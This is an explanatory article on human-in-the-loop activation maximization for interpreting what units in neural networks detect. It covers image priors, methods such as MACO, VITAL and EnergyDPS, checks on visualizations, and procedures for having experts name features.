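# Human-in-the-loop activation maximization for validating learned features

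## What activation maximization does and where people come into it

Activation maximization is a technique for finding out what a part of an artificial neural network has learned to detect. A program starts from an image, usually random noise, and alters it step by step so that the chosen part of the network responds more strongly. A person then looks at the result and says what it seems to show, such as fur or a wheel. The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat a range of images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a certain orientation.

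In human-in-the-loop activation maximization, a person, usually someone with relevant expertise, takes part in that search or judges its results. Researchers have assembled the practice from work on feature visualization (images that show what a part of a network detects), perception experiments, medical imaging and model debugging, and it has no single standard algorithm. In most published work the expert judges finished images, and few studies use those judgments to guide the search. The difference matters because an expert who has helped shape an image can no longer judge it independently.

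### Units, activations and features

A neural network that classifies images takes in each image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before, usually sets the negative ones to zero, and passes the results on. The last layer holds one number for each class, such as "bell pepper". During training, the network is shown labelled images and its weights are adjusted until the outputs match the labels. Nobody specifies what the layers between the input and the output should compute, so people have to work that out after training.

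One such weighted sum is a neuron, and its value for a given image is its activation. Many vision networks apply the same weights at every position in the image, and the resulting copies of a neuron form a channel. A "unit" here is the part of the network under study, which can be a neuron, a channel, a class output, or a direction in activation space (a fixed mixture of many neurons). A "feature" is the property of the input to which a unit responds, and a "reading" is an expert's stated hypothesis about what that property is. Other papers use these words more loosely. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, uses "neuron", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably.

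### The search

Activation maximization looks for the image

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for image $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less realistic, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The usual way to find $x^*$ is gradient ascent:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \, \nabla J(x_t), \qquad J(x) = a(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

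For every pixel value, the program computes how much a small increase would raise or lower the total score $J$, and these slopes together form the gradient $\nabla J$. The program then moves all the values at once in the direction that raises the score, by an amount that depends on the step size $\epsilon$, and repeats until the score stops rising or it reaches a step limit. As Nguyen and colleagues note, this resembles training, except that the image changes while the weights stay fixed. The search climbs to a nearby peak in the score, which may not be the highest one.

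Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named the method in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a June 2009 technical report from the Université de Montréal. They applied it to networks trained on handwritten digits and on tiny patches of natural images, and held the magnitude of the image being optimized, $\|x\|$, fixed instead of using a penalty.

A made-up two-pixel example shows what the penalty does. Let the unit's activation be $a(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$. Without a penalty there is no best image, because every step brightens both pixels and the activation rises without limit. Now let $\lambda = 1$ and let the penalty be $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, which discourages extreme values. The slope of the score is $3 - x_1$ for the first pixel and $1 - x_2$ for the second. Both are zero at $(3, 1)$, where the activation is 10. Starting from $(0, 0)$ with a step size of 0.5, the search passes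 through $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(2.25, 0.75)$ and converges to $(3, 1)$. The pixel values in the resulting image have the same 3:1 ratio as the unit's weights, and doubling $\lambda$ would halve both values without changing that ratio.

Next we add a smoothness penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)^2$, because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike. The slopes are now zero where $2x_1 - x_2 = 3$ and $2x_2 - x_1 = 1$, and the best image moves to about $(2.33, 1.67)$, with an activation of 8.67. The first pixel was three times as bright as the second and is now 1.4 times as bright, although the unit has not changed. An expert who saw only this image would say that the unit responds almost evenly to the two pixels, but the evenness would have come from the penalty.

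An image prior is any constraint or penalty that keeps the image close to realistic ones. The term comes from probability. Nguyen and colleagues point out that penalising the squared size of the pixel values amounts to assuming that images follow a bell curve centred on zero. More generally, if $p(x)$ is the probability of an image under some model of realistic images, setting $R(x) = -\log p(x)$ makes the search favour images that are both probable and strongly activating. The image the expert sees therefore depends on both the unit and someone's model of what images look like.

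### Why the search needs a prior at all

The penalty is necessary with real networks, even though it means that the network alone does not determine the picture. Nguyen and colleagues show this for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a version of the early image classifier AlexNet. Without the penalty, the search produced an image that the network classified as a bell pepper but that looks to a person like fine-grained speckle.

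Part of the reason is the number of input values. CaffeNet takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, about 155,000 values, and small changes to each of them can add up to a very large response without drawing any object. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, add that photographs consist mostly of broad, slowly varying patterns, while the gradient often has large components in the fine, rapidly varying ones, so ascent moves the image away from anything a camera would record. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, trace some of the speckle to layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring values, which leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. They also say that the cause is not fully understood.

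The speckle is closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs with very slight changes that make the network give them an entirely different label, such as "ostrich" for a school bus. The speckle is a true finding about the network, which really does respond to it, but a person can't name anything in it.

### Natural exemplars and what they run together

An easier way to get realistic pictures is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most, often the top nine. These photographs are called natural exemplars. *DORA* (2022) also counts them as a form of activation maximization, but here the term covers only synthesised images.

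Photographs often show several things together, which makes it hard to tell which one a unit detects. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to a picture of a bird on a branch. The unit could be detecting either the bird or the branch, and more photographs help only if some show one without the other.

In the two-pixel example, suppose that both pixels have the same brightness $k$ in every photograph in the collection. The unit $3x_1 + x_2$ then gives $4k$, as do the units $4x_1$, which ignores the second pixel, and $2x_1 + 2x_2$. The three units rank the photographs identically, so they have the same exemplars, and no expert could tell them apart by looking. The search with the plain size penalty separates them, because it returns $(3, 1)$, $(4, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$ respectively. Olah and colleagues make this point when they argue that optimisation separates the things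 that cause a response from those that merely accompany the causes.

The advantage shrinks as the prior gets stronger. With a heavy enough smoothness penalty, all of these units end up near $(2, 2)$, the same result the photographs give. Olah and colleagues place the methods on a spectrum from no prior, which produces speckle, to dataset examples, which contain misleading correlations. A prior learned from photographs of birds on branches may well add a branch to the image, even if the unit responds only to birds.

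Exemplars have other weaknesses. The collection may lack the photograph that would settle a question, and it is unclear how to summarise many photographs in one description. But exemplars show the range of things that activate a unit weakly, moderately and strongly, which a single optimised image does not. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, still describe a trade-off in which retrieved photographs may activate the unit only weakly, while optimised images may activate it strongly but resemble no photograph. Using both kinds of image seems sensible, since they fail in different ways.

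### Units that respond to several things

Many units respond to more than one feature, although the discussion so far has assumed one feature per unit. Olah and colleagues show a neuron that responds to cat faces, fox faces, and car bodies. Such a unit is called polysemantic, and no single name can describe it correctly. Worse, a search that reaches only one local maximum may produce only an image of a cat, and the expert will then give a confident but incomplete interpretation.

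The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share them. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to split the first network's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains that a sparse autoencoder has a middle layer much wider than the layer it reads, whereas an ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer before reconstructing it. The paper describes the result as an approximate decomposition, in which the original activations are roughly a weighted sum of feature directions.

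In a made-up layer of two neurons, cats produce the activations $(1, 0)$, trees $(0, 1)$ and cars $(1, 1)$. Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first responds to cats and cars and the second to trees and cars. A sparse autoencoder with three directions could assign one to each kind of thing. It could then encode $(1, 1)$ as either a car or a cat and a tree. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the autoencoder is trained to keep few directions active, which favours the car. This is usually correct if cats rarely appear beside trees, but when a cat does appear beside a tree, the autoencoder encodes the pair as a car.

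The directions can then serve as units for activation maximization. *SALVE* (2025) does this for an image classifier, with penalties on pixel size and roughness much like those in the two-pixel example. Whether the directions are better units than neurons is less settled than their popularity suggests. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports a user study on AlexNet in which people found the main directions of variation in the activations more interpretable than the most important neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in language models form as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders do, though vision networks may differ. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that sparse autoencoders do not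 yield a unique decomposition, and that individual features can vary between independently trained autoencoders. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis in its own right, which seems correct because an expert can only validate features of the unit she is shown.

### What "validating a learned feature" can mean

Validating a learned feature can mean checking that a unit responds to some pattern X, that the network uses X to produce its output, or that X is proper evidence for the task. A feature can pass one of these checks and fail another.

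Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees with no birds. They then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly. When they removed the bird with an image editor, the caption still mentioned a bird. The output therefore responds to branches, and the edited photograph suggests that the network relies on them for ordinary pictures too, even though a branch is poor evidence that a bird is present. The researchers judged finished images and used their judgement to design a new test of the network, not to guide the optimisation.

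Judging whether a unit responds to X takes someone who can recognise X. Almost anyone can recognise a bird, but recognising a texture in a tissue sample takes a pathologist, and a machine-learning engineer may see only pink swirls in the same image. An interpretation based on one picture also has to hold for images that the expert has not yet seen.

Even an expert cannot tell by looking whether the network uses X. Hu and colleagues distinguish information that a network represents from information that its later computations use, and cite networks that encoded properties of language their task did not require. The same gap exists in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point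 about vision networks, where a feature's top images can be visually coherent without showing that the feature influences anything downstream. Testing that influence requires a researcher or engineer who can change the input or the activations and measure the output. The gap is narrower for a class output because the unit is itself the output, but a pattern that drives it in a synthetic image may still matter little in ordinary photographs.

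Whether feature X is proper evidence for a label is a question about the world, which the domain specialist has the authority to answer. A spurious feature, such as a fence in photographs of llamas, occurs with the correct label in the training data but isn't evidence for it. The network's behaviour alone cannot expose a spurious feature, because a network that relies on the fence may still be very accurate on photographs from the same source. Hu and colleagues likewise hold that claims about the world need evidence from outside the model. A physician's judgement is one form of such evidence, but it may not be enough where medical knowledge is uncertain.

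### Where people act

People choose the unit and the prior before any image is generated, and small differences in these choices change the result. If the unit is a class output, one can maximise either the raw score for the class or the probability that the network computes from all the class scores. When two classes both score 2, each has a probability of 50%. Lowering one score to −1 raises the other class's probability to about 95% without adding any features of that class to the image. Olah and colleagues found that maximising raw scores gave better-looking images. Nguyen and colleagues favour the logarithm of the probability because they consider images made from raw scores unselective. An image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike. An expert asked what distinguishes a hartebeest for this network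 could therefore reach different answers depending on which quantity was maximised, a choice she did not see.

A person then selects the images and names what they show. Erhan and colleagues ran the search from nine random starting points for each unit and found that most led to roughly the same pattern. When the image patches were slightly larger, the runs no longer agreed. For such cases, they suggest averaging the results, keeping the strongest or displaying them all, and each option gives the expert different images to interpret. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron that seemed, from a single optimised image, to detect the tops of dogs' heads. A varied set of images, some without eyes, suggested that it detected fur instead.

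An expert can also correct or steer the images, for instance through a steering term, which is added to the objective to reward images a person prefers or asks for. Human judgement enters the optimisation itself only at this point. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, would reserve "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the machine decides with guidance from a person. They use "AI-in-the-loop" for systems in which the person decides and the machine assists. Their paper does not cover feature visualization, but by their definition an expert naming finished images is an example of AI-in-the-loop, as is most of the work labelled human-in-the-loop. They argue that AI-in-the-loop systems should be evaluated by their effect on the person. By that standard, how high the activation climbs would matter less than whether the expert comes to understand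 the network better.

Finally, someone can test the reading. The strongest tests are interventions, in which someone changes the input or the activations to see whether the response changes as the reading predicts. Erasing the bird from the photograph was one. A weaker check is to compare the reading with photographs that weren't used to form it. Olah and colleagues did this for the fur neuron and found the reading broadly correct, though one of the photographs that activated the neuron showed a spoon similar to dog fur in texture and colour.

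## Producing images that an expert can judge

Before an expert sees an image, someone has chosen the unit, the prior and the starting point, and has usually discarded settings whose results looked bad. Any of these choices can add content to the image that is unrelated to the unit. In all the human studies described below, participants judged finished images, and nobody fed their answers back into the search.

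### Choosing the unit

An expert can judge images more easily when the unit they represent responds to only one thing. For one neuron in the vision model DINOv3, Zhou and colleagues found that the four photographs that activated it most showed unrelated subjects, and that three synthesis methods gave three different results, often little more than texture. Directions from a sparse autoencoder should have this problem less.

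Zhou and colleagues checked this in a small pilot. They drew 100 neurons and 100 directions at random and generated four images for each, using their method (described below). The directions came from a transcoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, then rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four shared a concept. The neurons averaged 2.24 and the directions 2.90. Ratings above 2.5 counted as successes, which gave success rates of 28% for the neurons and 74% for the directions.

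That gap is big but probably deserves some discounting. No person rated these images. The directions' average rating is also identical to the one GPT-5.4 gave in the paper's main study, which drew its 100 directions at random from those with high activations. If the pilot reused them, it compared selected directions with unselected neurons. And a high rating only means that four images share something nameable, which would also happen if the generator drew dogs for almost every unit.

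The program also needs a single number to maximise, but a convolutional unit has a value at every position in the image. Zhou and colleagues give 30% of the weight to the highest value and 70% to the average of the positive values. They found this more stable than using the highest value alone, and less prone to repeated textures.

### From penalties to generator networks

The earliest priors penalised extreme or rough pixel values, or blurred the image slightly after every step. They removed much of the speckle, but Nguyen and colleagues report in their survey that an image for "bell pepper" still often had pieces of pepper scattered all over it. Adding another patch of shiny green skin is an easy way to raise the activation, so nothing pushes the search towards one whole pepper. An expert can't tell from such a picture whether the network has learned the shape of a pepper or only its skin.

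Random transformations attack the speckle in another way. Before each step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly and computes the gradient for the altered version. Over many steps it therefore maximises an average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\,a(\tau(x))\,\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a randomly chosen transformation. Speckle that works only when every pixel sits in exactly the right place stops working after a shift of a few pixels, and the search abandons it. The surviving patterns are those that tolerate small movements. This suits most objects, though it could misrepresent a unit that really does depend on exact size or orientation.

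In their 2017 article, Olah and colleagues combined such transformations with a Fourier parameterisation, which represents any image as a sum of waves, from broad ones spanning the whole frame to fine ones alternating from pixel to pixel. The program adjusts the waves instead of the pixels and multiplies the broad ones by a larger weight.

The two-pixel example from the previous section shows the effect. Two pixels have only two waves, the average brightness $u$ and half the difference $v$, with $x_1 = u + v$ and $x_2 = u - v$. The unit $3x_1 + x_2$ then equals $4u + 2v$. One gradient step of size 1 from zero gives $u = 4$ and $v = 2$, so the pixels are $(6, 2)$, the same 3:1 ratio as the unit's weights. If we double the weight of the broad wave, so that $x_1 = 2u + v$ and $x_2 = 2u - v$, the activation becomes $8u + 2v$. One step then gives $u = 8$ and $v = 2$, and the pixels are $(18, 14)$,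 a ratio of about 1.3:1. Doubling the weight made the image almost even without any penalty.

The weights make broad patterns easy to produce but do not rule out fine ones. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) found that images made this way for a vision transformer, a newer type of network, had far more of their energy in the fine waves than photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Olah and colleagues needed at least a dozen transformations for VGG, an older network, but Fel and colleagues report that no number of transformations makes the method work on modern networks.

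Generator networks solved the realism problem much more thoroughly. In the version that the Nguyen survey describes, researchers train a second network $G$ to turn a code $h$ of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image. The search then runs over codes,

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big[\, a(G(h)) - R(h) \,\big]$$

and can only return images that the generator is able to draw. Colours look natural and objects are mostly whole. But nobody can separate what the unit contributed from what the generator did, which is why Fel and colleagues, and Görgün and colleagues after them, looked for ways to do without one.

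### MACO: fixed Fourier magnitudes

Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Fel and colleagues compute the average magnitude of every wave across ImageNet, hold those values fixed, and search over the phases only:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\, a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big) \Big]$$

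Here $r$ holds the average magnitudes, $\varphi$ holds the phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. The method, MACO, varies the phases because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. It has no penalty weight $\lambda$ to set, and it needs only two transformations, random cropping and added noise.

Every MACO image therefore has the mixture of coarse and fine detail of an average photograph, whichever unit it is for. This constraint is severe with two pixels. Suppose photographs have a half-difference of 0.5 and an average brightness of 2. With both magnitudes fixed, the search can choose only the signs. The unit $3x_1 + x_2$ yields $(2.5, 1.5)$, and so does $4x_1$, which ignores the second pixel. Real images have tens of thousands of phases to vary, so much less information is lost, but the image for a unit that detects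 an unusual amount of fine detail still can't contain that amount. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image, including one that reveals a spurious feature, may have to depart from the natural spectrum.

The human study of MACO had 174 participants, not counting 17 who were excluded for scoring significantly below chance. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and had to pick the one that a network's class output would favour. As a guide, some saw MACO images for that output, some saw images made with the 2017 method, and some saw none. Compared with no images, the MACO images raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 2.5, or about 2 when a mask faded out the regions that the search had barely changed. The 2017 images gave no significant improvement over no images.

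This is decent evidence that the prior matters to people, but the units were class outputs such as "broccoli" and "hot dog". Participants already knew what those should respond to, whereas they wouldn't know this for a hidden unit. Such a study can also easily mislead. In an earlier pilot with a different choice of which part to cover, participants who saw no visualizations were right 83% of the time, so Fel and colleagues had to change the design.

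### VITAL: matching the activations of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces activation maximisation with matching to reference images. It alters a random image until its activations in several layers of the network have a similar distribution to those of the references. For a class output, the references are 50 random training photographs of the class. For a hidden neuron, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

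The matching works by sorting each channel's values. Suppose a channel responds to beaks, and its values at four positions in the synthesised image are 9, 8, 7 and 0 because the search has drawn three beaks. In the reference photographs, the sorted values average 6, 1, 0 and 0. The program pulls each value towards the reference value of the same rank, so the 9 should become 6, the 8 should become 1, and the 7 should become 0, which leaves one beak. This is how VITAL suppresses the repeated fragments that earlier methods produced. But sorting discards position, so parts can end up in odd places, and the supplement to *VITAL* shows a Persian cat and a husky with unrealistic structure.

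The larger worry is that the references bring back correlations found in natural exemplars, such as branches with birds. For hidden neurons, Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response. They calculate this by tracing the response backwards through the network. In a supplementary experiment, they apply the same weighting to the class "agaric". The resulting image keeps the mushroom's cap and the colour of its spore print but loses the stem. They describe this as a trade-off, because people recognise a whole mushroom more easily, while the trimmed image is closer to what the network uses. The trimmed image is probably better for checking a network for spurious features.

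A contamination test in the same supplement shows how much the references matter. Görgün and colleagues added 5, 10 or 20 photographs of other classes to the references and used CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text, to classify the resulting images. CLIP's accuracy fell from 67% without the added photographs to 61%, 56% and 47%, respectively. The network under study still put at least 99.8% of the images in the intended class. So the network can assign an image to the intended class even when the image contains things from the wrong photographs.

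In the main study comparing VITAL with MACO, 58 people rated how well images fitted a class name or a set of reference patches, and described other images in their own words. VITAL's images got many more high ratings than MACO's. Descriptions of VITAL's images were also closer to the true class, by more than 0.2 at the median on a measure of text similarity.

A further study with 42 people used a version of the task from Fel and colleagues. For nine hidden neurons, participants were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the 2017 method. For four class outputs, the figures were 100%, 92.9% and 90.5%, and an older method, DeepInversion, also reached 100%. These percentages are consistent with 126 answers per method for the neurons and 42 for the classes, so VITAL would have led MACO by eight answers on the neurons and three on the classes. The supplement reports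 no group without visualizations, so it is hard to say how many correct answers depended on them. VITAL's lead may well be real, but this study alone is weak evidence for it.

### The 2026 method: a distribution instead of a best image

The highest-scoring image may be quite untypical of what activates the unit in practice. Zhou and colleagues therefore look for a whole distribution of images, $q$. It should stay as close as possible to $p$, the distribution of natural images, while the average activation reaches a chosen level. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and the solution is

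$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta a(x)}}{Z}$$

where $\beta$ rises with the chosen level and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each image keeps its natural probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its activation.

Suppose that 90% of photographs leave a unit at 0, 9% show an empty tennis court and give 1, and 1% show a court with a ball and give 3. The shares become 67%, 18% and 15% with $\beta = 1$, and 16%, 12% and 72% with $\beta = 2$. Plain activation maximization would show only the ball, so an expert would name the ball and miss the court. These numbers are made up, but the pattern resembles a direction that Zhou and colleagues found in DINOv3. Its images showed green, court-like surfaces and line markings at lower activations and a tennis ball at higher ones.

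To draw images from $q$, Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step their program, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished image, computes the unit's activation on that estimate, and adjusts the image slightly to raise the activation. This only approximates $q$, because the exact adjustment cannot be computed in general.

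The diffusion model forces the image to resemble the natural pictures it was trained on. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their model, trained on ImageNet, with one trained only on faces, an automatic score of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48. They concede that a natural-image prior can miss evidence that matters to the network but doesn't look natural. Adversarial speckle would be an example.

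Four people and two language models rated the images for 100 directions without knowing which method had made them. The reported human averages, on the same scale from 1 to 4, are 2.92 for EnergyDPS, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for DiffExplainer, which steers a diffusion model through a learned text prompt. The individual scores in the appendix average 2.88, 2.02 and 1.79, which puts MACO ahead of DiffExplainer but keeps EnergyDPS first. All four people rated EnergyDPS highest, by 0.13 to 1.33 points over the runner-up. Unlike the task from Fel and colleagues, this one did not involve predicting the network's behaviour, so the ratings show that the images are easier to name but not whether the names are right.

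### Getting different candidates

Repeating the search with several random seeds often gives near-copies of one image, so researchers have looked for other ways to get variety. One is a diversity term. The program searches for several images at once and maximises

$$\sum_i a(x_i) \;-\; \mu \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_j)$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how alike two images are and $\mu$ sets how much that counts. Nguyen and colleagues object in their survey that nobody knows how different the images should be, or by which measure. A large $\mu$ will produce differences to which the unit is indifferent, such as red fur and blue fur. That can still be useful if the activation stays equally high for both, since the expert then learns that colour doesn't matter. If the activation drops, the extra images are simply worse examples.

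Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, get variety from the starting point. For a class output, their procedure runs as follows:

1. Pass the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class through the network and record 4,096 activations from a late layer for each.
2. Compress these to 50 numbers, and then to two, so that similar photographs lie close together on a map.
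3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest to the centre of each cluster, which gives a blurry image.
5. Start the search from that blurry image instead of from noise.

The images for "grocery store" showed rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. For hidden units, the method used the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated the unit most. The method is good at revealing things an expert would otherwise miss, but the number of clusters, ten, was chosen in advance, and the clusters reflect the photographs at least as much as the unit. One image for "bow tie" shows cats wearing bow ties, but the search began from an average of such photographs, so the cats may be left over from that starting image.

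Clustering can also help with polysemantic units. In the VITAL supplement, a MACO image for channel 485 of one network activates the channel for two unrelated reasons, "burrito" and "dog body". Clustering the reference patches first gives a separate image for each, which an expert can name much more easily.

The time it takes to generate images limits how many candidates are practical. On one high-end graphics processor, Zhou and colleagues needed 48 seconds per image with MACO and 96 with EnergyDPS, so nine candidates take about 7 and 14 minutes. That is fine if the images are prepared in advance, but awkward if an expert wants to change something and see new images.

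### Tuning by eye

Researchers who develop these methods look at the images, change a setting and run the search again. This is a full human loop, because a person's judgement alters the optimisation, but hardly anyone records it. The 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues gives a few examples. They averaged 15 photographs per cluster because this worked better than 1, 50, 100 or 200, and they tried several smaller sets of top images for hidden units without seeing "qualitative improvements", but they did not show the data for either comparison. They also noticed in early experiments that heavy smoothing produced a blurry but single, centred object, so they designed a procedure that begins with heavy smoothing and then refines the centre more than the edges. The centred objects in the results therefore partly reflect the designers' preferences, and an expert could wrongly attribute them entirely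 to the network.

Human judgment also doesn't reliably predict an image's measured quality. Görgün and colleagues found MACO images more readable at a resolution of 1,024 pixels than at 224. For ResNet50, however, the share that the network itself assigned to the intended class fell from 29% to 2% at the higher resolution, and CLIP's accuracy fell from 13% to under 2%. It isn't clear whether to trust the human judgment or the measurements, since both models, unlike people, work on small images.

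Someone has to choose the settings, and tuning them isn't misconduct. But tuning selects for images that look recognizable, and the expert then treats this as evidence about the unit. A sensible precaution would be to tune the settings on one group of units, apply them unchanged to the units the expert will judge, and keep a list of what was tried.

### Checks to run before asking an expert

The activation is the easiest thing to check. If the unit responds much less to the synthesised image than to the photographs that activate it most, the image is a poor example of what the unit detects. Görgün and colleagues made this comparison for 90 hidden neurons, with three seeds each, using the 50 ImageNet photographs that activated each neuron most. They report the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that a random synthesised image activates the neuron more than a random one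 of those photographs. The two methods that explicitly maximise activation, the 2017 method and MACO, scored 0.31 and 0.26, so their images usually activated the neuron less than the photographs did. VITAL scored 0.56.

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) reports the opposite pattern, in which visualizations usually activate units far more than natural images do. The networks and settings differ, so someone has to check each unit's activation rather than infer it from the method. A very high activation is also a warning, because it means the image pushes the unit outside its normal range. Before comparing methods, Zhou and colleagues tune each one so that its images activate the unit about as much as the top four photographs do, which seems a good default.

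The next check is stability across seeds. If different seeds produce images that people would name differently, the unit may be polysemantic or the search may be failing, and more seeds or cluster starts can help decide which. Even if the seeds agree, the unit may still have other peaks.

Geirhos and colleagues use a more demanding check, testing whether the network processes visualizations and natural images alike. A good image for "cat" should contain paws and other cat features, so it should activate many of the same intermediate units as a photograph of a cat. For each layer, they compare this similarity with that between two photographs of the same class, which is the most one could expect of a visualization, and with that between photographs of different classes. They find that standard, unmanipulated networks process visualizations and natural images along largely different paths,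 and conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

That conclusion may be somewhat too strong. An image that isolates one feature lacks a photograph's background and other objects, so we should expect some difference, although this explanation is weaker for a class output. Still, the result weakens the usual inference, in which an expert names a pattern in the synthesised image and assumes that it also drives the unit in photographs. VITAL would probably do better on this test because it is designed to make activations resemble those of photographs. For the same reason, a good score would be less informative about VITAL than about a method that doesn't optimise for that resemblance.

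Geirhos and colleagues also show that a visualization can be altered while the network's behaviour on natural images stays essentially the same. They call a method unreliable if two units can have the same visualization but behave differently on the relevant data. They prove that feature visualization can be reliable only for an extremely small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general when we know nothing about their internal structure.

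Two made-up units illustrate the problem. Each takes one pixel as input, with brightness from 0 to 10. Unit A's activation equals the brightness, while unit B's stays at zero up to 9 and then rises steeply. Both peak at 10, so the search returns the same white pixel for both, although they behave quite differently at brightnesses between 0 and 9. If we knew beforehand that a unit was a plain weighted sum, we could learn nearly everything about it from the image, as we did from $(3, 1)$ for the unit $3x_1 + x_2$ in the earlier example. The guarantee therefore has to come from knowledge of the network. Geirhos and colleagues accordingly suggest building networks with more structure, and they state that visualizations remain useful. Their proof is about what an image can guarantee, so an expert's reading of an image may still be correct.

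### When the input is text

The search described so far changes the input in small steps. This works for pixels, which can become slightly brighter, but not for the tokens a language model reads, which are words or pieces of words, because no token lies halfway between "cat" and "car". The gradient still indicates a direction in which the activation would rise, but following it usually leads to a point that corresponds to no token. Programs therefore use the gradient only to shortlist replacements for each token, then run the model on the resulting texts and keep the best.

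*Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) builds on this approach and adapts a method that other researchers developed for adversarial attacks. Its prior is fluency, the probability a language model assigns to the text. The method collects the texts with the highest activations at many levels of fluency, instead of fixing a single trade-off between the two. The expert gets a series that runs from ordinary sentences with moderate activations to near-gibberish with high ones, and can see where the text stops making sense.

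Zhou and colleagues argue that images are a harder case than text because their meanings are entangled and have no discrete units. An expert can read every token in an optimised text, while a swirl in an image may have no name. But a readable token can be there only because it made the sentence fluent.

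## Having experts select and name what the images show

Suppose a hospital has a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin in purple ink before removing a lesion, and suppose the ink appears mostly in photographs of malignant lesions. The network could then have learned to treat ink as a sign of cancer. An engineer suspects that one hidden channel detects ink, so she runs activation maximization on it and asks two dermatologists what the resulting images show.

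She could easily get the answer she expects without learning anything about the channel. If she picks the image that looks most like ink and mentions her suspicion, the dermatologists will probably agree with her. Natarajan and colleagues list confirmation bias (seeing what one expects) and conformity bias (going along with others) among the problems human experts bring to such systems. The procedure below combines safeguards from several studies, none of which uses all of them.

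### A procedure for naming a unit

The engineer first generates several images per unit, say ten from different seeds, and shows the expert all of them beside the unit's natural exemplars. Several images make the expert less likely to settle on an interpretation that fits only one of the unit's activation peaks, and the exemplars show whether the pattern also appears in real photographs.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, used a display of this kind to compare six vision models. For each sparse autoencoder feature, participants saw one image synthesised with MACO, nine photographs that activated the feature strongly, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph the feature responded. They saw all of these at once, so it is unclear how much the synthesised image contributed to their answers. An engineer could check this by asking people to interpret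 the synthesised images alone, then again after seeing the photographs.

Each dermatologist then writes a reading alone, before seeing a class label, the engineer's guess or the other dermatologist's answer. Görgün and colleagues note that rating an image against a given class name carried the largest implicit bias of the three tasks in their main study, because the name reveals what the image is meant to show. The two dermatologists can discuss their readings afterwards, but the engineer should keep the originals, because agreement reached in discussion is not independent.

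A reading should be specific enough that images could prove it wrong. "Ink" is a weak reading, while "purple lines on skin, but not purple bruises" also specifies which images should leave the channel inactive. A little evidence suggests that this specificity matters. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), 16 people described two sparse autoencoder features from real photographs, then predicted the features' activations on 20 others. The feature was completely inactive in six of those 20. Seven people recognised all or almost all of these cases, and the researchers found on inspection that these seven had written more detailed descriptions than the rest.

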